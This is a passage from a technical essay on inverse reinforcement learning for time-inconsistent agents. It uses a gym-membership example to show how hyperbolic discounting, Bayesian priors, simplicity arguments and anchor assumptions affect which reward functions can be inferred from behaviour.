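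Other kinds of agent need different rewards to keep their behaviour the same once enjoying is worth nothing:

| Agent | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | −1 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Resolute | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Naive | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | −1 | −1 | 0 |

For the exponential agent, shaping only moves reward between neighbouring steps. Taking 30 from the reward for enjoying adds 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 to the reward for exercising and leaves the reward for buying unchanged. For the naive agent, the reward for buying, two steps earlier, also changes, because the agent trades off exercise against its benefits at a different rate at the start than at the gym. The sophisticated agent's reward for buying stays at −1 only because it expected from the start to go home.

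This is why no simple formula gives the new reward from the old reward and Φ. How much a potential changes the rewards further back depends on which plan the agent thinks is best, and therefore on all the other rewards and the transition probabilities. Naive potential shaping is therefore specific to one environment. Suppose the gym stops people from leaving before they have exercised. Buying is still worth 1 to the naive agent under the original reward, but only 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 under the alternative, so with η = 1 the probability of buying is 73% under the original and 62% under the alternative. For the exponential agent, buying would still be worth the same under both of its rewards, about 10.9.

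### Using the reward with a different discount function

Suppose an assistant infers a reward from the naive agent's behaviour and computes the best plan for an exponential planner with γ = 0.95. Under the original reward, exercising is worth −16 + 28.5 = 12.5 and buying is worth about 10.9, so the planner buys and exercises. Under the alternative, exercising is worth −1, so the planner buys and goes home.

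An exponential planner behaves differently under the two rewards, whatever its γ. Under the original reward, it exercises if γ is above about 0.59 and otherwise never buys. Under the alternative, it buys and goes home for every γ.

Skalse and Abate prove two general versions of this failure. In both, the analyst observes one agent, with discount function d₁, and wants to compute the policy of a second agent, with discount function d₂. Each agent can be resolute, naive or sophisticated, and can have any inverse temperature.

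Theorem 8 assumes that d₁ and d₂ differ at some delay short enough to occur in an episode (at most n − 1 for a set of n states). Then there is an episodic environment in which, for any reward R₁, another reward R₂ gives the observed agent the same policy as R₁ but gives the other agent a different one. If the observed agent's discounting is not exponential over those delays, R₁ and R₂ can also have different optimal policies for an exponential planner.

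The proof uses an environment with one real choice, between ending the episode at once and entering a long corridor. Adding x to the reward for ending at once and x/d₁(t) to the reward t steps down the corridor doesn't change the observed agent's behaviour, because it weights the later reward by d₁(t), so both options gain x. For an agent with d₂, the corridor gains x × d₂(t)/d₁(t) instead. For example, an agent with d₁(t) = 1/(1 + t) values an extra 3 two steps later the same as an extra 1 now, but an exponential planner with γ = 0.95 values that 3 at about 2.7.

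Theorem 9 extends this result from one environment to almost all of them. The environment need only be episodic and have at least one controllable state, but the two discount functions must differ at a delay of exactly one step. A controllable state is a non-terminal state that the agent can make more or less likely by its choice of action somewhere. Under these conditions, for any R₁ there is an R₂ that leaves the observed agent's policy unchanged but changes the other agent's. If d₁(1) differs from γ, R₂ can also change the optimal policy of an exponential planner with discount factor γ.

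This time the proof adds x to the reward for entering a controllable state and subtracts x/d₁(1) from the reward for every action in that state. In the gym example, d₁(1) is 1/2. Setting x = 13 changes the reward for buying from −1 to 12, for exercising from −16 to −42, and for going home after buying from 0 to −26. The naive agent behaves as before. But for the exponential planner with γ = 0.95, the value of buying falls from about 10.9 to −0.8, so the planner now stays at home. Raising x further lowers this value without limit.

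Theorem 9 doesn't apply when the discount functions agree at one step, but the transfer can still fail. For example, the hyperbolic agent and an exponential planner with γ = 1/2 both give the next step a weight of 1/2. The exponential planner stays at home under the original gym reward but buys under the alternative.

Neither theorem covers what the naive agent would do if it kept the same discount function but stuck to its first plan, or learned to foresee its own behaviour. The two gym rewards give different predictions here too. Under the original reward, a resolute agent exercises and a sophisticated one never buys. Under the alternative, both buy and then go home. So even an analyst who knows the discount function exactly cannot tell from the naive agent's choices whether better self-control would get it to exercise.

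### Why resolute agents are harder to characterise

Skalse and Abate give no equivalent of Theorems 6 and 7 for resolute agents. Because a resolute agent's choices can depend on time, keeping its behaviour the same requires a potential Φ(s, t) for each state and time. But the reward cannot depend on time, so for many choices of Φ(s, t) no suitable reward exists and the backward induction fails.

This may mean that a resolute agent's behaviour leaves less ambiguity than a naive agent's. One of the paper's examples, given for a different purpose, shows how. An agent can arrive in a state either at the start or two steps later, and there it chooses between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 a step later. With d(t) = 1/(1 + t), a resolute agent that arrives at the start compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If it arrives two steps later, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits.

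Let A be the difference between the two actions' immediate rewards, and B the difference between the rewards that follow a step later. The agent's noisy choices at the two times give the analyst two equations:

A + B/2 = 1/2

A/3 + B/4 = −1/12

The only solution is A = 2 and B = −3, which are the true values. The analyst can now predict how an agent with any other discount function would choose in that state. If the resolute agent had discounted exponentially, the later gap would have been γ² times the earlier one, and the second equation would have added no information.

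This example is an exception to Theorem 9, which Skalse and Abate state for all three kinds of agent. Their construction leaves a resolute agent's behaviour unchanged at time t only if d(t+1) = d(t)d(1), and only exponential discounting satisfies this at every t. The theorem still holds for a resolute agent in the gym, where buying is possible only at the first step. Theorem 8 is not affected, because the agent in that theorem's corridor environment faces the choice only at the start.

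### When the discount function is unknown as well

So far the analyst has known how the observed agent discounts. With real people, the analyst usually has to infer both the discount function and the reward from the same behaviour.

Under the alternative gym reward, nothing after buying is worth having, so patience makes no difference. An exponential agent with any γ assigns a value of 1 to buying and −1 to exercising, as the naive agent does under the original reward. An analyst who sees people buy memberships and go home therefore cannot tell whether they are naive hyperbolic discounters who value fitness or consistent planners who do not value it.

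Learning one of the rewards would not be enough to identify the remaining rewards and the discount weights. Suppose the analyst knows that the benefits of exercise have a reward of 30. The observed choices at the gym then imply only that the reward for exercising plus 30 × d(1) equals −1, where d(1) is the weight on the next step. A reward of −16 for exercising fits if d(1) is 1/2, and a reward of −29.5 fits if d(1) is 0.95.

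*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) proves a general version of this for quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It studies a sophisticated agent that makes choices over a fixed number of periods. The analyst and the agent both know the transition probabilities, and the analyst also knows the distribution of the private shocks to each option. One reference action has a utility of zero in every state and period. Theorem 1 says that for every pair (β, δ), exactly one set of utilities for the other actions reproduces the observed choice probabilities. The proof starts in the last period, where the choice probabilities give the utilities directly, and works backwards. In each earlier period, the value of continuing has already been calculated, so present utility must account for the part of the agent's choices that this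 value doesn't explain.

In the gym example, enjoying the benefits is the only option in its state, so it has to be the reference action there, and its utility is set to zero. The observed choices then give exercising a utility of −1 for every β and δ. The agent in this model foresees the shocks to its later choices, so having a choice at the gym is worth log(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.31, and the utility of buying is 1 − 0.31βδ. With β = δ = 1 this is 0.69, and with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 it is 0.84. Both sets of values fit the data perfectly. Setting the utility of enjoying the benefits to zero rules out the original reward, which an analyst could easily miss because the step looks like a harmless convention. Abbring and colleagues say that this normalisation is a substantive assumption, and that data on choices and states cannot reject it.

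Theorem 1 allows utilities to change from one period to the next, but the freedom does not come only from those changes, because Theorem 4 proves the same result for an infinite horizon with utilities that never change. Since β = 1 is permitted, an exponential agent can always explain the data. Identifying β and δ therefore requires further data or an added assumption, such as an exclusion restriction.

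The backward induction in Skalse and Abate's proof also gives a broader result, which they do not state. In an episodic environment, an analyst can take any noisy behaviour that depends only on the current state and use the logarithms of the observed probabilities, divided by η, as target Q-values. The induction then produces a reward with those Q-values for any discount function, whether the agent is naive or sophisticated. Such behaviour is therefore no evidence about the discount function, or about whether the agent foresees its own changes of mind, unless the analyst restricts the rewards.

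Some restrictions are not enough to identify present bias. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider a person who has to finish a task, such as a tax return, before a deadline. Each day the net benefit of doing it is drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the analyst does not know. A person who puts the task off may be present-biased or may be waiting for a day when it is less trouble, and the analyst cannot tell which, even knowing the exact probability of completion on every day. If the person is either sophisticated or fully naive, then for any β, any δ and any completion probabilities that never fall as the deadline approaches, some distribution of benefits fits those probabilities exactly.

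Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming a shape for the payoff distribution. In an example by Heidhues and Strack, the person has no present bias (β = 1) and the payoffs are uniformly distributed. The analyst knows δ and the distribution's mean and variance, but assumes that its shape is normal, log-normal, logistic or extreme-value. The estimates of β then range from 0.56 to 0.82. Some of these wrong models fit so closely that the analyst would struggle to detect the mistake in a finite sample.

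Machine-learning researchers have met the same problem with exponential agents. Yao, Doshi-Velez and Engelhardt note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that a larger set of rewards fits the experts' behaviour when their discount factors are unknown. According to Rawat and Rust, econometricians usually treat the discount factor as known. This removes the extra ambiguity, but a wrong value can cause errors.

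### Is inverse reinforcement learning insufficient?

Skalse and Abate's theorems on non-exponential discounting show that a reward learned from an agent with one discount function may give the wrong policy for an agent with another. They conclude that "IRL alone can be insufficient to adequately characterise the preferences of such agents". In their abstract they make the stronger claim that IRL generally cannot identify "the correct optimal policy", but it is unclear which policy is correct for an agent whose preferences shift over time.

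As with exponential agents, the ambiguity doesn't matter if the analyst only wants to predict behaviour in the same environment. It also doesn't matter if the analyst thinks a naive agent should have whatever its present self wants, because its behaviour already reveals that.

The failure can also occur with exponential agents, since both theorems apply when d₁ and d₂ are two exponential functions, as they were for the student whose γ fell from 0.9 to 0.5. But it arises less often for them, because an analyst who wants to help an exponential agent can normally use the agent's own discount factor. For a quasi-hyperbolic agent, the long-run criterion drops the present bias, which changes the weight on the next step from βδ to δ. These weights differ whenever β is below 1, so Theorem 9 applies to naive and sophisticated agents in almost every episodic environment. Anyone who regards present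 bias as a mistake to be corrected therefore needs something beyond the agent's choices in that environment.

How bad the resulting advice can be depends on how large the rewards are allowed to be. In the proof of Theorem 9, the change x alters the value of entering the controllable state by x(1 − d₂(1)/d₁(1)) for the other agent. Any difference between the weights can reverse a decision, but x must be very large if the weights are close. For the long-run criterion, the factor is 1 − 1/β. Moving 10 units of reward shifts the value by about 0.7 at the β of 0.938 that Cheung and colleagues estimate for money, and by 3.3 at their estimate of 0.75 for other rewards. If an analyst can rule out very large rewards, this construction poses little risk when the choices are about money, but a greater risk when they are about food or exercise.

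The restriction to episodic environments is partly necessary, because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity and a steady reward that never ended would have infinite value. Some of the paper's results extend to environments that are certain to end but have no fixed time limit. In one example, an agent can repeatedly take a small treat before starting on a long path to a large prize. If it expects never to start, it would rather start now, and if it expects to start next time, it would rather have one more treat first, so the only sophisticated policy is to choose at random. For sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agents, the infinite-horizon theorem by Abbring and colleagues shows that reward and discounting remain jointly ambiguous even when there is no last period to work back from.

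## Probability distributions over rewards

The gym agent's choices fit many rewards, some of which imply that it should exercise and others that it should go home. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an analyst who must still advise the agent can give each reward a probability and pick the advice that is best on average. But the agent's behaviour can't distinguish between these rewards, so their relative probabilities come entirely from the prior.

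### From prior to posterior

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a prior P(R) over reward functions. The data D are pairs of states and actions (s₁, a₁), …, (s_k, a_k). They assume a Boltzmann-rational agent whose policy doesn't change over time, so the probability of the data under a reward R, called the likelihood, is a product with one factor per choice:

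P(D | R) = Π_i [exp(ηQ*(s_i, a_i)) / Σ_b exp(ηQ*(s_i, b))]

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the analyst's distribution after seeing the data:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

Suppose an analyst observing the student with the exam knows every reward except the film's, which is equally likely to be 8 or 9.5. Working has a Q* of 9, so with η = 1 the student works on 73% of evenings if the film is worth 8 and on 38% if it is worth 9.5. Each evening of work multiplies the odds in favour of 8 by 0.73/0.38, or about 1.9. After five evenings of work in a row, the odds are 27 to 1.

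With many unknown rewards, P(D) is an integral that cannot be calculated directly. Ramachandran and Amir instead draw samples with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which moves over a grid of reward functions by proposing a small change to the current reward at each step. If the new reward has a higher posterior probability, the algorithm accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts it with a probability equal to the new reward's posterior probability divided by the current one's. P(D) cancels in this ratio. Finding Q* for each proposal takes the most computation, so PolicyWalk keeps the current optimal policy and updates it only when the new reward makes another action better. In randomly generated environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less reward.

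The paper's formula for the posterior keeps exp(ηΣQ*) but wrongly treats the denominators of the likelihood as constant, when they depend on R. For the student's two equivalent rewards, R and R', and one evening of working followed by the exam, the Q* values add up to 19 under R and 9 under R'. The shortened formula would therefore favour R over R' by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With the denominators restored, the evening has a probability of 0.64 under both rewards.

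The same holds for any two rewards R₁ and R₂ that produce the same policy. Every factor in their likelihoods is equal, so data leave their odds where the prior put them:

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)] = P(R₁) / P(R₂)

### Generic priors applied to the gym

When the analyst knows nothing in particular about the rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between two bounds. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior, both of which peak at zero. For planning problems they propose a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the range, since a few goal states should have high rewards and the rest low ones.

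None of the papers discussed here applies these priors to the gym, so this calculation is original. It assumes that the analyst knows the agent's noisy choices exactly and knows that the agent is naive with d(t) = 1/(1 + t) and η = 1. It also sets the reward for going home to zero. The only free number is then e, the reward for enjoying the benefits of exercise. The reward for exercising must be −1 − e/2, and the reward for buying must be 1 if e ≤ 6 and 1.5 − e/12 if e > 6. Setting e = 30 gives the original reward (−1, −16, 30) for buying, exercising and enjoying, and e = 0 gives the alternative (1, −1, 0).

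A Laplace prior of scale 10 has density proportional to exp(−|r|/10) for each reward r. The absolute values sum to 47 for the original rewards and 2 for the alternative, so the prior favours the alternative by e^4.5, or about 90 to 1. For a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 10, the squares sum to 1,157 and 2, so the odds are e^(1155/200), or about 320 to 1. By the argument above, further observation of the gym will not change these odds.

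| Prior | Odds, alternative to original | Most probable reward | Probability that a planner with γ = 0.95 should exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −40 to 40 | 1 to 1 | all tied | 47% |
| Laplace, scale 10 | 90 to 1 | (1, −1, 0) | 33% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 10 | 320 to 1 | (1, −0.8, −0.4) | 39% |
| Laplace, plus knowledge of the fee | 1 to 33 | (−0.55, −13.3, 24.6) | 99% |

Widening the prior weakens the preference (a Laplace scale of 100 gives odds of only 1.6 to 1) but doesn't reverse it. A self-control problem typically involves a large cost now and a larger benefit later, which nearly cancel in the agent's present valuation. Any prior that penalises large rewards assigns a low probability to that combination, and a higher one to the agent simply liking what it does.

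The last row of the table adds the ordinary knowledge that people don't enjoy paying fees. The analyst replaces the prior for buying with a Gaussian of mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. The alternative's reward of 1 for buying is four standard deviations from the mean, where the density is lower than at the peak by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. The odds become 33 to 1 in favour of the original. The new prior also gives the analyst indirect information about the value of fitness, because if paying is unpleasant, a naive agent must buy the membership for the sake of something it plans to do later.

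### Priors with more structure

A sparse prior gives higher probability to rewards with many zeros. In the gym example, three members of the family have one zero each: (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, −2) and (0, −10, 18). Counting zeros alone does not distinguish them, although a planner with γ = 0.95 would exercise under the third and not under the others. Counting zeros does exclude the original reward, which has none.

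Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, apply sparsity to changes in the reward over time by looking for the reward that fits the behaviour with the fewest switches. This selects one reward and does not give a full probability distribution. Their agent is entropy-regularised, discounts exponentially and acts for a fixed number of steps, and its reward may differ at every step. Such problems are usually hard to solve exactly, but Shehab et al. prove that a simple method solves this one in polynomial time. It works backwards from the last step, keeping the reward constant for as long as some constant reward can explain the policy, then begins a new interval.

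The method was tested on a 5 × 5 grid over 50 steps, with five switches in the true reward. Given the exact policy, it found all five in each of ten trials. When the policy was estimated from demonstrations, eight million trajectories were enough to recover the switches perfectly, but with one million the method found 3.5 switches on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1. The method errs towards simpler rewards because an imprecisely estimated policy is compatible with a reward that changes less.

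Their low-rank prior assumes that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features. They put the rewards in a matrix with one column per time step, whose rank is the number of features. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Rewards learned this way transferred well to grids with new obstacles. They scored each policy by the log-likelihood it gave to sample trajectories from the true optimal policy. On a grid with barriers, the policy from the learned reward scored −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for a standard method that assumed a constant reward.

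Neither idea helps in the gym example. The agent can be in each state at only one time, so a constant reward can always explain its choices, and there are no switches to minimise. A constant reward also gives a matrix of rank one, whatever its values.

A prior can also relate the rewards of different states or different people. In tests on adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior under which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, and it did significantly better than priors that treated the states separately. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the observations into groups and explain each group with a much simpler reward.

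A hierarchical prior treats each person's reward as a draw from a population whose make-up is uncertain. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, use a Dirichlet process, which doesn't fix the number of types in advance. The method assigns each trajectory either to an existing type, with a probability that depends on the type's size and how well its reward explains the trajectory, or to a new type. With 20 trajectories from two kinds of expert, it sorted every trajectory correctly. With three kinds, it scored only 0.48 to 0.58 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute this to experts with different rewards often taking similar paths. In the gym example, people who want to be fit and people who just like having a membership would behave identically,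 so a hierarchical model could not learn the share of each, however many people the analyst observed.

Language models could supply the kind of everyday knowledge that reversed the odds in the gym example. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write candidate reward functions as code and improve them by evolutionary search until they fit expert demonstrations. They report accurate rewards in simulated robot control, grid-world tasks and phone apps, and a person can read and check the code. The search is not Bayesian, but the model's tendency to propose some programs rather than others works much like a prior. Its training text presumably includes the fact that people buy gym memberships to get fit, but the model would also pick up common mistakes about other people's motives.

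### Reducing the distribution to one reward

Planning algorithms usually need a single reward function, and there is a strong justification for using the posterior mean. For a fixed policy and fixed discount weights, expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals the expected return under the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward therefore has the smallest expected loss. Their proof is for exponential discounting, but expected return is linear in the rewards for any fixed discount weights. An assistant that has settled on a criterion for judging the gym agent's plans can therefore use the mean too.

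The most probable reward has no such guarantee. Ramachandran and Amir warn that a posterior in IRL typically has several peaks, and the highest may not be representative. They also show that, if the policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's original algorithm amounts to choosing the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, so anyone using it in that setting implicitly assumes that prior.

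Under the Laplace prior of scale 10, the mean reward in the gym is about (0.89, −0.72, −0.56). A naive agent with this reward would buy a membership 71% of the time, not 73% as in the behaviour from which the reward was inferred. This mismatch cannot occur for a Boltzmann-rational exponential agent, because potential shaping is linear, so the average of equivalent rewards is also equivalent. For the naive agent, the reward for buying depends on which plan looks best from the start. The family of rewards that fit the behaviour therefore has a kink at e = 6, and averaging across the kink gives a reward outside the family. The mean is still the right reward for planning, but an analyst should not use it to predict what the agent will do.

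Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, object to the uniform prior. They prove that giving every reward between −1 and 1 equal weight can make some policies more probable than others before any data arrive. For example, if all the student's rewards are independent and uniform, working is optimal about 62% of the time and the film 38%, because working leads to a second choice and the better of two random rewards is usually positive.

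Their remedy is a uniform prior over a different set, in which they bound the values of states and the advantages of actions (how far each action falls short of the best) instead of the rewards themselves. They prove that every deterministic policy is then equally probable for an optimal agent. For noisy agents, the corresponding result covers policies that give every action some minimum probability. The average of all the rewards in this set that fit the observed policy is the reward centroid. It is the posterior mean under their prior when the policy is known exactly, and apart from rescaling it has a simple formula:

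- optimal agent: 1 for the action the agent takes in a visited state, 0 for any other action there
- entropy-regularised agent: log π(a | s)
- Boltzmann-rational agent: log π(a | s) − log max_b π(b | s)

The two formulas for noisy agents assume that the agent visits every state. An analyst needs little data to find the centroid for an optimal agent. If the agent visits m states, each appearing in a trajectory with probability at least p, and each trajectory has at least as many steps as the environment has states, then log(m/δ)/p trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with probability 1 − δ. With 20 visited states, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 60 trajectories.

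When the prior treats all policies alike, these formulas recover little about the reward. The centroid for an entropy-regularised agent is the trivial estimator, which gives every future state zero value. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the gym data give these rewards: at the start, 0 for buying and −1 for going home; at the gym, −1 for exercising and 0 for going home. Adding 1 to both rewards at the start changes no choice and produces the alternative reward, (1, −1, 0). An assistant planning with this reward would never send the agent to exercise.

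Lazzati and Metelli offer the centroid as a compromise for cases where the analyst has only demonstrations and must act in a new environment. They don't claim that real rewards come from their prior. In their simulations on 10 × 10 grids, where the new environment reversed the direction of every movement, the resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's actions. Repeating them is a reasonable default if the actions are good in themselves, but not if they are good because of the states they lead to.

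### Adding discounting and self-knowledge to the prior

When the analyst doesn't know how the agent discounts, the prior has to cover the reward R, the discount function d and the agent's type Y (naive, sophisticated or consistent):

P(R, d, Y | D) ∝ P(D | R, d, Y) P(R, d, Y)

Two combinations of reward and type that imply the same policy keep their prior odds, as two rewards did before. But the probability of a type depends on all the rewards that would make that type behave as observed. A type becomes more probable if many plausible rewards would produce the behaviour, and less probable if only an unusual reward would.

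In the gym example, the evidence for naivety therefore depends on the prior for the fee. With equal prior odds and a Laplace prior of scale 10 on every reward, exact knowledge of the choices favours a naive agent over an exponential one with γ = 0.95 by only 1.3 to 1, and does not favour it over a sophisticated one. If the analyst again expects the fee to be a cost of about 1, the odds rise to 67 to 1 and 52 to 1. Only the naive agent could be paying for benefits it will never get. Exponential and sophisticated agents know they probably won't exercise, so if they behave this way, they must get a reward of 1 from the act of buying.

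*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model of this kind for people choosing where to eat. Its unknowns are the agent's utilities, its beliefs about which restaurants are open, its type, its hyperbolic parameter k and its noise level. Each has an independent uniform prior on a bounded interval. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can tempt an agent who is close to it even if its total utility is low. Evans et al. approximated the continuous quantities on a grid and computed the posterior by enumerating the possibilities.

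Their main example is a small map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, passes a branch on the way and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer. Under the model, either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the café slightly more than the doughnut. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, which is what a sophisticated agent with similar preferences would do.

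Two experiments then compared the model's inferences with people's. In the first, 120 people were told that the agent knew the area and had previously gone to the café. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the most plausible. In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs (she didn't know about the nearer branch) or simple preferences (she likes the farther one better) more often than time inconsistency. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because inconsistency produces these paths only for a narrow range of utilities.

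In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, by Beth's detour. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, and 54% of the subjects agreed. That is weak evidence that most people would agree, since the paper's 95% interval of ±7 points includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, 7 points is the standard error, and the interval should be about ±14. The agents were also fictional, with no real preferences to check against, so agreement with the subjects shows only that the model's inferences resemble people's.

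The model can learn about self-control from a few short walks because its prior excludes most of the equivalent rewards. Under this prior, utility comes from restaurants and is the same on every walk. Alice therefore cannot get utility from the pavement outside the café, although a reward function that included such utility could explain her path without any inconsistency.

### Simplicity and irrationality

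A uniform prior over three or four types of agent leaves out most of the ways people could be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that including every possible way and favoring simple explanations would not be enough to infer people's preferences.

A pair (p, R) describes a person by their planner p and reward function R. The planner can be any function from rewards to policies, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

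First, every reward is compatible with every policy, because for any R there is a planner that outputs π whatever its input. Without assumptions about the planner, we therefore can't infer anything about the reward from behaviour. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because the planner can ignore the reward there too. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a result by Everitt and colleagues, that for any policy an assistant follows, there is a reward under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

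Next they introduce a simplicity prior. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that three absurd pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

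In the proof, running the simplest compatible pair produces π, and a few extra lines of code turn π into each absurd pair. Each absurd pair is therefore longer than the simplest one by at most a small constant. The second pair's reward is the same as Lazzati and Metelli's centroid for an optimal agent.

The third step negates the reward in the sensible explanation. If (p, R) is compatible with π, so is the pair made up of −R and a planner that flips the sign of its input before applying p. The new pair takes only a few more symbols to write down. For the gym agent, it describes someone who hates being fit and pursues the opposite of what they want, while making the mistakes of a naive hyperbolic discounter.

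Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this informally. A sensible pair must specify every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It also contains information that the policy lacks, because people from different cultures, and even the same person on different days, disagree about what counts as a mistake. And after thousands of years of trying, nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour.

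The first three steps are sound, but the last is much weaker. Although the sensible pair is complex, there may be no simpler way to generate the same behaviour. If people have something like goals and a flawed way of pursuing them, describing both may be the shortest way to describe what they do. A description that contains more information also doesn't have to be longer. For example, the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe may be the shortest description of actual events, even though they also imply what would have happened under other conditions, which a list of those events does not.

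If the conjecture is false, simplicity might still favour the sensible pair, though only through a small difference in program length. A standard simplicity prior halves a program's probability for each additional bit. If wrapping or negating adds ten bits, the prior favours the sensible pair by about 1,000 to 1, which would be enough. But the number of added bits depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. A conclusion about what someone wants should not depend on that choice.

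Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the idea work. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the first absurd pair, since it runs about as fast as π itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the pair with zero reward, and limiting only the planner's favours the other two. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other absurd pairs would meet this requirement.

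They conclude that inference needs normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which cannot be learned from observation alone. People routinely work out what others want, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. The prior used by Evans and colleagues contains several such assumptions. It assigns zero probability to planners that ignore or invert the reward, and it treats hyperbolic discounting as a bias in how Alice pursues her preferences rather than as one of them.

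Evidence about how a person makes decisions could also help identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker, holding a strong hand against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are good, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her action is the same in both cases, but her decision procedure is different, so someone who could see which procedure she was using could tell what she wanted. They would first have to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob, and working that out for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

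## Assumptions about the form of the reward

A prior makes some rewards less probable than others. An analyst who is more confident can rule rewards out altogether, for instance by assuming that nobody enjoys paying a gym fee. Econometricians mostly work this way. If the assumption is true and strong enough, only one reward fits the behaviour, but a false assumption may also leave only one reward, which will be the wrong one.

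### Actions whose reward the analyst knows

Noisy behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward, so the analyst needs one extra fact per state. Usually the analyst fixes the reward of one action, called an anchor, in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes a more general version for entropy-regularised agents, in which the analyst fixes a weighted average of the actions' rewards in each state. Putting all the weight on one action gives an ordinary anchor, and the anchor action can differ from state to state.

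Many papers set the anchor to zero out of convenience, not knowledge, which in the gym example ruled out the true reward. An anchor based on real knowledge does much better, as an original calculation for the naive agent shows. Suppose the analyst knows the agent's choice probabilities, knows that η = 1, and fixes going home at 0 and buying at its price of −1. Let x be the reward for exercising and e the reward for enjoying the benefits. With d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), the choices at the gym and at the start give

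x + e/(1 + k) = −1

−1 + x/(1 + k) + e/(1 + 2k) = 1

If the analyst knows that k = 1, the only solution is x = −16 and e = 30, the original reward. If the analyst does not know k, every positive k has its own solution:

| k | Exercise | Enjoy | Lowest γ at which an exponential planner joins and exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −33 | 48 | 0.72 |
| 1 | −16 | 30 | 0.59 |
| 2 | −9.75 | 26.25 | 0.46 |

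These rewards differ a lot but support similar advice. Enjoying the benefits is worth at least 26 for every k. A planner with γ = 0.95 would send the agent to exercise for any k above about 0.06, and k could be smaller only if the benefits were worth more than 1,000.

Whether one more anchor reveals k depends on which reward it fixes. The solutions satisfy x = −5 − 8/k − 3/k², which increases with k, so an analyst who knew that exercising is worth −16 could conclude that k = 1. Knowing that the benefits are worth 30 would leave two possibilities, k = 1 with x = −16 and k ≈ 3.7 with x ≈ −7.4.

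The fee also rules out exponential discounting, since an exponential agent would need a reward of 1 for buying to behave this way. Whether it rules out sophisticated agents depends on whether they expect noise in their own later choices. Skalse and Abate's sophisticated agent expects to go home, so it would not pay the fee. Abbring and colleagues' sophisticated agent knows that it has a 27% chance of exercising, and it may pay the fee for that chance. In that model, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, rewards of about −14.7 for exercising and 27.4 for the benefits reproduce the behaviour exactly.

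To convert a price in dollars into a reward such as −1, the analyst has to know how much a dollar matters compared with the noise in the agent's choices. Mistakes in this conversion lead to larger mistakes in the inferred value of the benefits. With k = 1, for example, an error of 1 in the reward for buying shifts that value by 12.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

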